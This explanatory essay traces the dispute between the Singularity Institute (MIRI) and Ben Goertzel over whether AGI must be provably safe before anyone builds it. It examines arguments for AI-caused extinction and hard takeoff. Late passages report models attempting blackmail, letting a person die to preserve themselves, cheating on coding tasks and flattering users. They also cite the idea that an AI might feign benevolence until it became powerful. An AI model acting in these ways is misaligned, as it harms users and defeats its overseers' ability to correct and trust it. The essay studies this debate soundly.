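# Prove it safe first, or build and learn: the dispute between the Singularity Institute and Ben Goertzel over AGI

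## Who was arguing, and how did the disagreement begin?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel have disagreed since about 2000 over how people should build a machine as intelligent as themselves. The Institute, a small American nonprofit that has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, came to hold that nobody should build advanced machines of this kind without a design known to be safe, because doing so would very probably end the human race. Goertzel answered that such a design may be out of reach, and that people will have to learn what makes these machines safe by building early, limited versions. The Institute's view can be called the safety-first position, and Goertzel's can be called parallel development, since safety and capability would advance together.

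The Singularity Institute and Goertzel were almost allies at first. Both wanted superhuman AI to exist and thought it could do enormous good, and Goertzel accepted that in the worst case it could wipe out humanity. For two or three years he held the title of Director of Research at the Institute. They came to disagree about whether anyone could guarantee beforehand that such an AI would be safe, and whether there would be time to learn without that guarantee.

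### The basic ideas

At the turn of the century, most AI programs did one narrow job. In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) complained that the field dealt almost entirely with small aspects of intelligence. He contrasted this work with what he called "real AI", meaning programs with general intelligence, self-awareness and autonomy. The usual term is now artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can reason and act across as wide a range of tasks as a human can. A superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task.

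The usual route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement. Writing AI software is an intellectual task like any other, so a system that does it better than its makers could write a better version of itself, which could then do the same. The British mathematician I. J. Good published the idea in 1965. Nobody knows how fast this cycle would run, and that question is a large part of the dispute. A "hard takeoff" is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence too fast for people to intervene. The "Singularity" in the Institute's name refers to the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence. The magazine Reason (2007) reported that Yudkowsky traced this idea to the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

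Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder and for a long time its only full-time researcher, coined the term "Friendly AI" for advanced AI designed so that its goals stay beneficial to humans even as it rewrites itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length design document, defined it by outward behaviour, as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans. Yudkowsky made the problem much harder by requiring a solution to keep working however intelligent the system became. Good behaviour therefore could not depend on the AI being weak, dim or misinformed, and a careful designer should assume that people cannot restrain it by force.

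### An institute founded to build AGI

Yudkowsky was twenty when he and two Internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, incorporated the Institute on 27 July 2000. He never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He had been publishing plans for a superhuman AI on the web since his late teens. The Institute at first worked mainly over the Internet and relied on gifts from transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to exceed the present limits of the human body and mind.

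The Institute originally set out to build AI itself, which is surprising given what it later became. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a referenced chronology that Issa Rice began, reproduces the purpose that the Institute declared on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006, which was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky described a similar long-term purpose when the Institute gained charitable status in 2001. His announcement, preserved as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, said the Institute would design, develop and teach the "seed AI" that would become the first AI beyond human level. A seed AI is a system built to understand and modify itself, which makes it the starting point for recursive self-improvement.

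Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, whose first version dates from January 2000, laid out a sequence of technologies leading to superhuman AI, including a new programming language called Flare. The Institute formally launched the Flare project in July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. In KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001), Yudkowsky said that existing tools were inadequate for AI work, and that a language that its own programs could easily modify would let an AI inspect and alter its own code. The Institute cancelled the project in 2003. An old copy of Wikipedia's article *Singularity Institute* (2011) attributes this to a shift of effort towards Friendly AI.

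The Institute did not want to halt AI development in 2001 either. In the policy chapter listed in the contents of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (giving the technology up) and a plus sign beside "selective support". He also sounded hopeful about the technical problem. He argued that humans use complex mental machinery to tell friendly from unfriendly behaviour, and that if an AI could fully understand that machinery, its designers might not need to make any compromises.

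But between 2000 and 2003, according to the Timelines chronology, Yudkowsky came to see that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The Institute's declared purpose changed too, though more slowly. In 2007 it became "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", along with support for a wider research community. In 2010 it became "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", which made theory the first task instead of building a machine, as in 2000. Even so, the purpose declared in 2013 allowed the Institute to build a smarter-than-human system "as necessary".

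### The visit to Webmind

Goertzel is about a dozen years older than Yudkowsky and came to AI from mathematics. He spent eight years on the research faculties of universities in the United States and Australasia, according to UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, and then went into business. His New York company, Webmind, sold commercial software while trying to build an AGI. It had more than 120 employees, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*; Goertzel has put the AGI research team at 45. He has since led a series of AGI projects and, according to his curriculum vitae, *Goertzel CV May 2021*, founded the field's main conference series.

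Goertzel and Yudkowsky first argued in writing on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and related subjects that started in February 2000. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, a message of 24 October, Yudkowsky (2000) told the list that Goertzel had read his AI design paper and that the two had traded comments on Friendly AI. Goertzel seemed to have in mind an AI that grew in intelligence slowly and went on working within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one.

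Much of the later dispute already appears in that short message. Someone who expects a slow rise can plan to watch the system and correct it, but if the rise is fast, any protection must be in the design before it starts. Yudkowsky's fallback was to ask Goertzel to take precautions against a fast rise even if he did not believe in one.

In his 2025 essay *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky then came to New York, in 2000, to persuade Webmind "to maybe stop", or at least to think very hard about safety. On the same visit, he says, Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a language he was designing to create AGI. Goertzel sees a contradiction, which he thinks has lasted for decades, between the claim that anyone who builds AGI will kill everyone and the claim that Yudkowsky alone can build it safely.

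The documents from the time give a slightly different account. In *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, a message of 19 April, Yudkowsky (2001) mentions the visit in passing and writes that Goertzel afterwards asked him for a paper on how to make a "Friendly Webmind" with the company's existing architecture. Yudkowsky dropped everything else and delivered one, with diagrams, in about a week. Webmind then "immediately died", and what he called a potential test case was lost. The company had closed on 2 April 2001, as Goertzel (2001) recorded a week later in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*. Yudkowsky's message of October 2000 mentions only an exchange on a mailing list, so the visit probably took place in the last weeks of 2000 or early in 2001.

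Yudkowsky doesn't mention asking Webmind to stop in either of his two messages. He may well have done so in conversation, and Goertzel was there. But the messages record an attempt to get a safety design into somebody else's AGI project, which is consistent with the 2001 announcement in which the Institute spoke of beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects. Flare existed only as a plan. In April 2001 Yudkowsky explained that work on it could not begin until the Institute had someone to run it full-time, since the Institute's one full-time employee was busy with Friendly AI.

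Much of the contradiction disappears, because an organisation can consistently hold that AGI is lethal when built carelessly and that it should therefore build one carefully, which was the Institute's position in 2001. Goertzel's complaint is stronger if it is about how the Institute changed over time. When he debated it in 2010, it had given up practical AGI work, and when he answered it in 2025, it wanted everyone else to do the same.

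### Praise, and a chapter in a book

A first version of *Creating Friendly AI* went out for comment on 18 April 2001, two weeks after Webmind closed. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that he had planned a small side paper but had ended up, eight months later, with something more than twice as long as the rest of the work it belonged to. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June. It opens with endorsements from Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, and from Goertzel, who still signed himself as Webmind's chief technology officer and called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

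Endorsements are easy to give, and this one doesn't commit Goertzel to any particular claim in the text. But it does show that he took the safety problem seriously in 2001, when he read the Institute's fullest statement of it, admired it, and asked for a version that fitted his own system.

The next link between them was a book. In April 2002 Yudkowsky announced a draft of a long paper on how minds are organised, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. It became his chapter in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a volume that Goertzel edited with his long-time colleague Cassio Pennachin and that helped to establish the term. Goertzel gives the year of publication as 2005, but the book is dated 2007. The difference matters a little because the later date puts the book in the period when Goertzel and the Institute cooperated most closely.

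### Director of Research

Tyler Emerson became the Institute's executive director in March 2004. Under him, the Institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor and started an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit. About 600 people attended the second summit, in 2007, according to Reason magazine. Emerson also brought in Goertzel.

After Webmind, Goertzel had started another company, Novamente, which made AI characters for online games and virtual worlds while continuing to develop his general design. In 2008 the Institute and Novamente provided the seed funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, although nobody had a proof that it would be safe. The Institute gave a grant, and Novamente gave a large body of software that it had written between 2001 and 2007. That summer Google paid eleven students to work on OpenCog and a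 sister project, according to Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), which describes OpenCog's goal as "creating powerful AI at the human level and beyond".

The money came with the title of Director of Research, which Goertzel held from 2007 or 2008 until 2010. His own account from 2010 connects the title with the OpenCog funding of 2008, while the Timelines chronology, relying on the Institute's own history page, has him start in 2007. Biographies from the period support these dates. UMBC ebiquity lists him as Director of Research in a text written between the AGI conferences of 2008 and 2009, and Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Ben Goertzel*, a speaker's biography from 2009, still gives him the post. In 2025 Goertzel placed the appointment in "the early aughts", which cannot be right.

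Goertzel's job was narrower than his title suggested. The Lifeboat Foundation biography describes him as responsible for directing the Institute's whole research division, but he wrote in 2010 that he had never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. Other people ran the rest, and occasional talk of working in a more unified way came to nothing. His appointment therefore doesn't show that the Institute had adopted his approach, or that he had adopted theirs.

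Emerson left early in 2009, and on 16 February Michael Vassar announced that he was the Institute's president. The Institute's relations with OpenCog then "diminished substantially", in Goertzel's words. It decided that the project was no longer within its focus, and after some delay Goertzel gave up his title, which no longer matched his work. He reported no quarrel and stayed on as an adviser. He also served with Vassar on the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation that Goertzel chaired.

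Meanwhile, the Institute had turned its attention elsewhere. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community website about rational thinking, where the Institute soon found many of its recruits. In its review of that year, the Institute justified the site partly by the problems that people had to solve before anyone created "provably human-friendly powerful artificial intelligence". In a March 2010 blog post, Goertzel (2010) offered a simpler variant of one of Yudkowsky's schemes for giving an AI human values. He remarked that Yudkowsky had often expressed a wish for provably beneficial AGI. Goertzel wrote that his own variant would not deliver that, and he was not sure that Yudkowsky's would either.

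### October 2010

On 10 October 2010 Goertzel published *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?*, a post that was in effect an appeal for money. He wrote that he had just finished the last chapter of a 900-page book on his design, and that he sincerely believed he had a recipe for a human-level thinking machine. He and his colleagues had implemented perhaps 40 per cent of it. To do the rest at a good pace, he wanted 33 people at an average of $130,000 a year each. With hardware and an office, that came to about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years, and less than half that if the team worked abroad and hired locally. The first product would be an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual character with something like a small child's general intelligence, which people could teach and study. He admitted that he could be wrong, and estimated that the toddler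 would take three to eight years.

Readers who held the safety-first position took this as an announcement that Goertzel knew how to build AGI and lacked only the money. Later that month he described the response to a recent post about his AI project. He did not name the post, but this one fits. Many commenters influenced by the Institute argued that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everyone, and some added that they hoped his work would fail. One compared going ahead without complete certainty to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel thought this commenter probably had no direct tie to the Institute, but he stressed that others had expressed the same view to him privately.

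Several people then asked Goertzel to explain his position on the Institute's ideas, and he did so on 29 October 2010 in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). He gave the name "Scary Idea", still in use, to the claim that advancing to AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He said he had no objection to the Institute's existence or to most of what it did. He had enjoyed speaking at its Summits, and he thanked it for helping to get OpenCog started.

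Goertzel observed that by this time the Institute's research group was doing no practical AGI work. He thought this followed from its beliefs, because anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should not build AGI systems or publish theories of how to build them, and should instead look for a design they could prove safe in advance.

### Later exchanges

- **February 2012.** Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, set out a constructive version of Goertzel's position in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.
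- **March 2012.** Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the Institute's executive director in November 2011, published a long written dialogue with Goertzel.
- **2015.** Goertzel published an extended response to *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and to Yudkowsky's collected essays.
- **2025.** Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser in 2015, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel answered it with *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*.

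## What did the "Scary Idea" claim, and what argument supports it?

In his 2010 post, Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the view that progress towards advanced AGI is "highly likely" to end the human race unless the builders have a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", or something very like one. Later in the post, he put it more strongly, as the view that an AGI without such a design is "almost sure to kill us all". He said he was only approximating an idea that many people had expressed in many ways. He also complained that its supporters rarely explained what "provably" meant, which is itself a hard question.

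### Three separate claims

People tended to run three claims together:

- AGI could kill everyone.
- AGI without a theory that makes it safe probably will kill everyone.
- People should therefore stop working on AGI until they have such a theory.

The Scary Idea is the claim that AGI will probably cause human extinction if it is built before it is proved safe. Goertzel never disputed that AGI could kill everyone, and he thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI could too. But he denied that anybody had shown extinction to be likely. He worried much more about "nasty humans" using early AGI systems for mass destruction than about a hard takeoff.

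In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel wrote that he would give up his own work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would most probably destroy humanity. His disagreement with the Institute on this point was therefore almost entirely about how probable that outcome was.

Still, "probably fatal" doesn't by itself imply "everyone should stop", because one researcher who quits does not prevent the others from carrying on. The Institute knew this. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a short summary of the Institute's case, said that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. It proposed developing Friendly AI rather than a ban. The commenters who told Goertzel to stop in 2010 were therefore appealing to his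 conscience, and the demand that governments stop everybody came later.

### The argument that Goertzel pieced together

Goertzel said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea anywhere. He therefore put one together himself, from conversations and from what he could find online. It had four ingredients:

1. If someone picked a mind at random from all possible minds, it would very probably not be friendly to humans. It might simply ignore them and reuse the matter in their bodies.
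2. Human value is complex and fragile. An AGI with roughly human values might not be good enough, because it would probably drift quickly towards something with little or no respect for them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably Friendly design will very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

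The four reasons depend on one another. The last is nearly the conclusion, and the remarks about random minds and fragile values support it. According to the argument, if somebody builds an advanced AGI without a proven design, it will probably go through a hard takeoff, which would leave people unable to change its goals. Only a small fraction of possible minds have goals that fit human values closely enough, so this AGI's goals probably would not, and humanity would not survive.

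The last step does not require the AI to hate anyone. Yudkowsky and colleagues explained that humans need scarce resources that an AI may have other uses for. A superintelligence might, for instance, harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If another use of that energy served its goals better than supporting human life, people would be unlikely to survive.

Goertzel agreed that the argument made sense for anyone who accepted its premises. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but was not convinced of it, and he agreed much less with the other three. The claims that human values are fragile and that a takeoff would be sudden are factual and need their own evidence. The argument also has a logical difficulty, because nobody plans to build a random mind.

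### Random minds and designed minds

The idea of a space of possible minds comes from Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006). He finished a draft in August 2006, and the chapter appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a huge map of all possible minds, where one tiny circle contains every human being, a slightly larger one contains all biological life, and the rest is everything else. He wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

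The map shows how much room there is for unfriendly minds, but the probability that a particular project will produce one depends on how its builders choose their design. Engineers routinely build bridges even though most ways of arranging steel don't make one.

Yudkowsky used the same comparison. He pointed out that nobody can predict what an arbitrary computer program will do, even whether it will multiply two numbers correctly, yet engineers make chips that multiply reliably because they pick designs they understand. He used the map to warn readers against assuming that any intelligent system would think like a person. He thought that not knowing how to build a friendly AI was not deadly as long as researchers knew they did not know. In his view, the obvious path to catastrophe was a "mistaken belief that an AI will be friendly", held by people who had put together a working system without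 understanding it in depth.

This is a better argument than the one about random minds, because a builder who aims at friendliness isn't choosing a mind at random. But the aim helps only as far as the builder understands how the design produces the behaviour. The argument then depends mostly on the claim that human value is fragile. A well-meaning builder has a fair chance if a near miss is good enough, but good intentions help little if it isn't.

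Yudkowsky's chapter also gave no probability of extinction. He noted that actuarial statistics existed for asteroid strikes but not for AI catastrophes, and thought this made AI catastrophes more worrisome. Goertzel already knew of the chapter in 2010, since Yudkowsky had thanked him, along with Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson, for comments on the draft.

### What the steps multiply to

The numbers below illustrate the argument and are not anyone's estimates. Suppose someone has built an advanced AGI without a proven design. In the argument, three things must then happen to cause extinction. Each probability assumes that the earlier things have happened.

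| Step | Confident reader | Doubtful reader |
|---|---|---|
| The AGI goes through a hard takeoff | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Its goals then conflict with human survival | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| People fail to stop it, and die out | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **All three** | **0.73** | **0.21** |

The bottom row is the product of the other three: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.73, and 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 is 0.21.

Even a confident reader does not get to "almost sure". An overall probability of 0.95 requires about 0.98 for each step, and passing one half requires about 0.79 for each. People who feel fairly confident of each step in an argument often feel just as confident of the conclusion, but the conclusion is less probable because the probabilities of the steps multiply.

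The product covers only one route to disaster, though, so it is a minimum for the total risk. The doubtful reader thinks there is a 0.5 chance of no hard takeoff. If an AGI that improved slowly still had a 0.1 chance of ending the human race, that would add 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, and bring the total to 0.26.

A risk of 0.21 is far from certain doom, but many people would think it ample reason for caution. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the 2025 book in the online magazine The Argument, says Yudkowsky would ground a plane that had a 50-50 chance of crashing on takeoff, and call in the engineers afterwards. Most passengers would also want the plane grounded if the chance were one in five.

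But an airline loses little by grounding a plane, and it can do so alone. Goertzel believed that humanity might need AGI to survive its other dangerous technologies, and that people would not stop developing it. In the LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's post, one reader cited the economist Martin Weitzman's "Dismal Theorem", an argument from climate economics that the small chance of an extreme catastrophe can dominate a calculation of costs and benefits. This reasoning can justify great caution even when the probability is low, but it gives no reason to think the catastrophe is more likely, and it applies equally to catastrophes that AGI might prevent.

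### From "almost sure" to "better safe than sorry"

In 2010 Goertzel and his father taught a course on the Singularity at Rutgers University, and Anna Salamon of the Institute gave a guest lecture. Goertzel recalled in the 2012 dialogue, in paraphrase, that she told the students a superhuman AGI was "almost sure" to destroy humanity unless its builders based it carefully on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When he asked her why, she answered that a mind picked at random from mind space had effectively no chance of being friendly.

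Goertzel replied that he was not proposing a random mind. He wanted to build one with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, though it would pursue its goals more rationally than people do, and then raise it carefully and bring it into society. By his account, Salamon then argued instead that Goertzel had to admit the risk was not zero, and that with stakes so high it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel reported having much the same conversation with five other people connected with the Institute, including Yudkowsky and both of its previous leaders, Emerson and Vassar.

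Salamon did not take part in the dialogue, and Muehlhauser sympathised only on the condition that Goertzel was remembering these conversations correctly. If he was, both sides overlooked the wide range of probabilities between "almost sure" and "not zero". "Almost sure" means something like 0.95 or more, while the risk is "not zero" for nearly anything, including ordinary chemistry. A probability such as 0.21, far from both, would have been a respectable reason for alarm, but it would not have justified telling Goertzel that his success would kill everybody.

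It is reasonable to argue both from how likely the disaster is and from how bad it would be. Goertzel objected to people who confidently announced that it was likely, then defended only the argument about how bad it would be. He called this intellectually dishonest, and he had a personal reason to mind, because people were telling others that his research would almost certainly destroy humanity.

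The Institute's papers were much more cautious than its supporters were in conversation. In the 2010 summary, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that a broad range of AI designs "could" cause human extinction, but that they did not see it as their job to predict whether things would go well or badly. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, the rapid rise to superintelligence that recursive self-improvement might bring, "could" destroy everything people value. Goertzel called this paper "plain vanilla Singularitarianism". He found it agreeable but hedged almost to the point of being obvious, and did not consider it a defence of the Scary Idea.

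Goertzel therefore asked the Institute to publicly repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition common among its people for which no rigorous argument yet existed. Yudkowsky had told him several times that a clear argument need not be mathematical, and Goertzel agreed.

His model was a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. Chalmers argued in numbered steps that there will be human-level AI, that this will lead to AI above the human level, and that this will lead to AI far above it. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, a summary on LessWrong, notes that he qualified each step with "absent defeaters", meaning events such as a nuclear war that would interrupt the process. A reader who rejects the conclusion can say which step is wrong. After the 2010 post, Michael Anissimov,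 a long-time member of the Institute's staff, promised Goertzel a similar argument for the Scary Idea, but he had not delivered it by March 2012. Goertzel suspected that anyone who tried to write one would find "huge holes".

Muehlhauser conceded most of this. He agreed that the Scary Idea was a commonly held view at the Institute and that "a clear, formal argument for it has never been published", at least not to his satisfaction. He found it just as frustrating when people told newcomers to read through LessWrong. He planned to write up arguments for whatever he believed after formalising them, which might not be the Scary Idea. Goertzel thanked him for a "genuinely rational response".

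Not everyone thought this concession was necessary. In the comments on Muehlhauser and Goertzel's dialogue, one reader found it strange that people called the argument unwritten, and wrote it in a few lines. The reader argued that a hard takeoff would make an AI enormously powerful very quickly, that its goals would then become permanently fixed, and that the result would be horrible unless those goals included every value that matters to humans. An AI would have little chance of arriving at those values by itself. This summary is clear, but it only states the disputed premises, and Goertzel had asked for a defense of them.

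The exchange is often described as a dispute over who bears the burden of proof, and both sides could claim to have put it in the right place. Anyone who says that an AGI is almost sure to kill everybody needs to give an argument for that. But a person who proposes to build a superhuman AGI also needs to give some reason to think it safe enough, just as an engineer has to show that a bridge will stand and can't demand proof that it will fall. Goertzel therefore still had a burden to meet, even though the Institute had failed to meet its own. He answered that he did not have to meet it yet, because he wanted to start with his AGI toddler and leave the decision about superhuman AGI until people knew far more. His answer depends on early systems staying harmless long enough for people to learn something from them.

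### Attempts to write the argument down

The most direct reply to Goertzel's request came within the month but remained a draft. In *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, Kaj Sotala (2012) wrote that Goertzel had "a valid complaint" and set aside the argument about random minds. He restated Goertzel's proposal almost word for word, then argued that an AGI with friendly-looking goals and a caring upbringing would still have "a very large chance" of being unfriendly.

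Sotala assumed that people will eventually lose control of an AGI's goals and behaviour. By then it may understand perfectly well what people wanted, but that won't help unless this understanding guides its actions in the right way. To ensure that it does, the designers must define both their intentions and the concepts that make them up. But everyday concepts have no fully satisfactory definitions, and an AGI without human habits of inference would most likely learn them wrongly. It might then exploit any difference between its concepts and human ones, with catastrophic results. People could not reliably check for such differences in advance, because the AGI's concepts would be too hard to read. Sotala gave the example of an AGI that had nearly everything right but understood "time" differently, and destroyed humanity as a result.

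This argument answers Goertzel's objection about random minds. It also doesn't require a hard takeoff, since Sotala needed control to end eventually but not suddenly. But it has eight premises. If all eight are necessary, a reader who gives each one a probability of 0.9, assuming the ones before it are true, ends up with about 0.43 for the whole argument.

Sotala's readers found other problems. One with a background in theoretical computer science thought he had just numbered the paragraphs of an informal discussion, without even defining an AGI. Another, playing devil's advocate, asked why a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would misunderstand an instruction like "Make people happy." Sotala replied that an AGI does not interpret its programming, because the AGI is its programming. Similarly, people who learn why evolution made them hungry still get hungry. He meant to add this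 point to the draft, but later explained that the Institute had preferred to pay him for other work.

A software developer raised a different objection to the talk of mind space. He wrote that most random programs crash or run in simple loops, so an AI that works, improves itself and does not destroy itself is already far from random. He sketched an argument that such AIs would tend to protect all life, which he considered as plausible as the argument that they would end it, and then called both arguments baseless speculation.

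In 2008, Yudkowsky listed his opinions on AI in *What I Think, If Not Why*. By 2016 he had his own short, numbered version of the argument, to which the economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2016). Yudkowsky argued that AGI is not automatically nice, that by default it does things people regard as harmful, and that it will have ways of reaching great intelligence and power. He concluded that unfriendly AI is a critical problem to solve, which is a much weaker claim than the Scary Idea.

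Caplan objected even to the premise that AIs are not automatically nice. No creature or group is automatically nice, he wrote, humanity included, so the premise gives little reason to worry. To reach the conclusion, Yudkowsky would have to say that AIs have a "non-trivial chance" of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that plausible, but only because governments would make some AIs that way on purpose.

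Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Muehlhauser had been looking forward to, came out in 2014 and was the sort of book Goertzel had asked for. Bostrom separated the parts of the argument, named them and defended each one. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a system kind. Convergent instrumental goals are sub-goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, that help with a wide range of final goals. These two ideas, together with the possibility that the first superintelligence could outcompete everyone else, led him to treat catastrophe as a plausible default outcome. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a charity evaluator's review of the field, called the book the most detailed argument for one particular risk from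 AI, without endorsing everything in it. The book gave critics definite premises to attack, but the stronger claim that catastrophe was "almost sure", rather than a plausible default, still lacked an argument of the same quality.

In 2010 Goertzel wrote that most of the knowledgeable futurists who had come into close contact with the Institute's views did not accept the Scary Idea, and he named Hanson, Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, without quoting any of them. Hanson is the easiest to confirm, because he argued at length against Yudkowsky's view of hard takeoff in 2008. Their collected debate includes a chapter by Hanson called "What Core Argument?", which makes the same complaint Goertzel made two years later. The evidence for Kurzweil is mainly Goertzel's word, which he repeated in 2012. Bostrom is the doubtful case. Someone can decline to accept the Scary Idea because extinction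 seems unlikely, or because nobody can be almost sure of it, and Bostrom's book fits only the second reason. He never shared Goertzel's view that the worry was too speculative to act on.

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book devoted to the strong claim, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, summarise its thesis: if people train future AIs by methods like today's, the AIs will end up with preferences very different from human ones, and once they are more powerful than humans, they will kill everybody as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares no longer need to assume a random mind, because they argue that training itself produces strange preferences, "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They also rely less on a hard takeoff. Their decisive point is that engineers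 must do all their testing on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and the results must then hold for an AI that could.

The Argument's reviewer, who had been debating Yudkowsky for years and agreed with about half of the book, found that it argues at length for three premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The reviewer accepted the first premise but was uncertain, both before and after reading the book, whether it would be impossible to shape an AI's wants.

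According to the review, the book also assumes, with hardly any argument, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that just answers questions well and has no long-term goals. It likewise assumes that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The review concludes that the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states", and complains that readers have to reconstruct half the argument. Goertzel had said in 2010 that readers basically had to construct the argument for the Scary Idea themselves.

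The same reviewer still concluded that no company should be building superintelligence, and called it outrageous that anyone was trying. This middle position, that the case for near-certain doom is unproven but the remaining risk is still intolerable, was missing at Rutgers.

### Could any evidence count against it?

Barnett and colleagues, who work at the AI company Mechanize, made a more basic objection in November 2025. Like Goertzel, they had heard from critics that their work would destroy the world. They argued that if a theory of how training shapes an AI makes predictions only about future superintelligences, no observation can refute it in time to be useful. They therefore asked for a theory that also made testable predictions about weaker systems. They agreed that it would be unreasonable to demand proof from an actual hostile superintelligence.

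The evidence Yudkowsky and Soares list in the online material for their book includes Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, several models choosing in a constructed scenario to let a person die to preserve themselves, a model regularly cheating on coding tasks, and chatbots flattering users or drawing them into delusions. They say their theory of "alien drives" predicts exactly this behavior. Barnett and colleagues answered that blackmail, cheating and flattery are thoroughly human, and that such cases were rare among the millions of conversations people had with AIs every day. They added that Yudkowsky and Soares had not foreseen language models so capable and so easy to make friendly, and had then declared their theory compatible with such models.

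In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to part of this by arguing that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its real goals, because its makers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues thought this reasoning would justify suspecting anybody. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

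People trust a colleague's cookies because they have long experience of colleagues, but nobody has any experience of superintelligences, so the comparison is of limited help. The Institute's suspicion also predates polite chatbots. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that unsafe AIs might "actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful".

They made the claim too early for it to be an after-the-fact excuse, but that also makes it harder to test. Suppose a safe AI has a 0.99 chance of behaving well while it is weak, and a secretly dangerous one has a 0.9 chance. Someone who initially thinks the two are equally likely should lower the probability of danger only from 50 to about 48 per cent after seeing good behaviour. Bad behaviour would tell them far more, because it is ten times as likely from the dangerous AI.

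Barnett and colleagues also weaken their own charge. They say that the theory "would most naturally predict" AIs being caught plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. If so, the theory does make a prediction about present systems, and the evidence counts against it. Barnett and colleagues have shown only that Yudkowsky and Soares did not commit themselves in advance to which behaviour would count for or against the theory. That is a serious fault in people who claim near-certainty, but it does much less damage to anyone who claims only a substantial risk. Barnett and colleagues have a similar difficulty, because their confidence that developers can make AI safe by trial and correction also comes entirely from systems too weak to take over.

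## Would an AGI built and taught by people share human values?

The argument for the Scary Idea holds only if an advanced AGI ends up with goals that conflict with human survival. Goertzel thought this unlikely for an AGI that people had designed along roughly human lines and raised among themselves, while the Institute expected it even in that case. Most of their debate dates from 2009 to 2015, when no AI system had much like values to study. Language models now provide some evidence.

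### Random minds and raised ones

Goertzel had answered Anna Salamon's argument at Rutgers by saying he was not proposing a random mind. In his 2025 essay, he restated this reply in terms of probability. He called future AGIs our "mind children", drawn from a "very biased distribution" of minds that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

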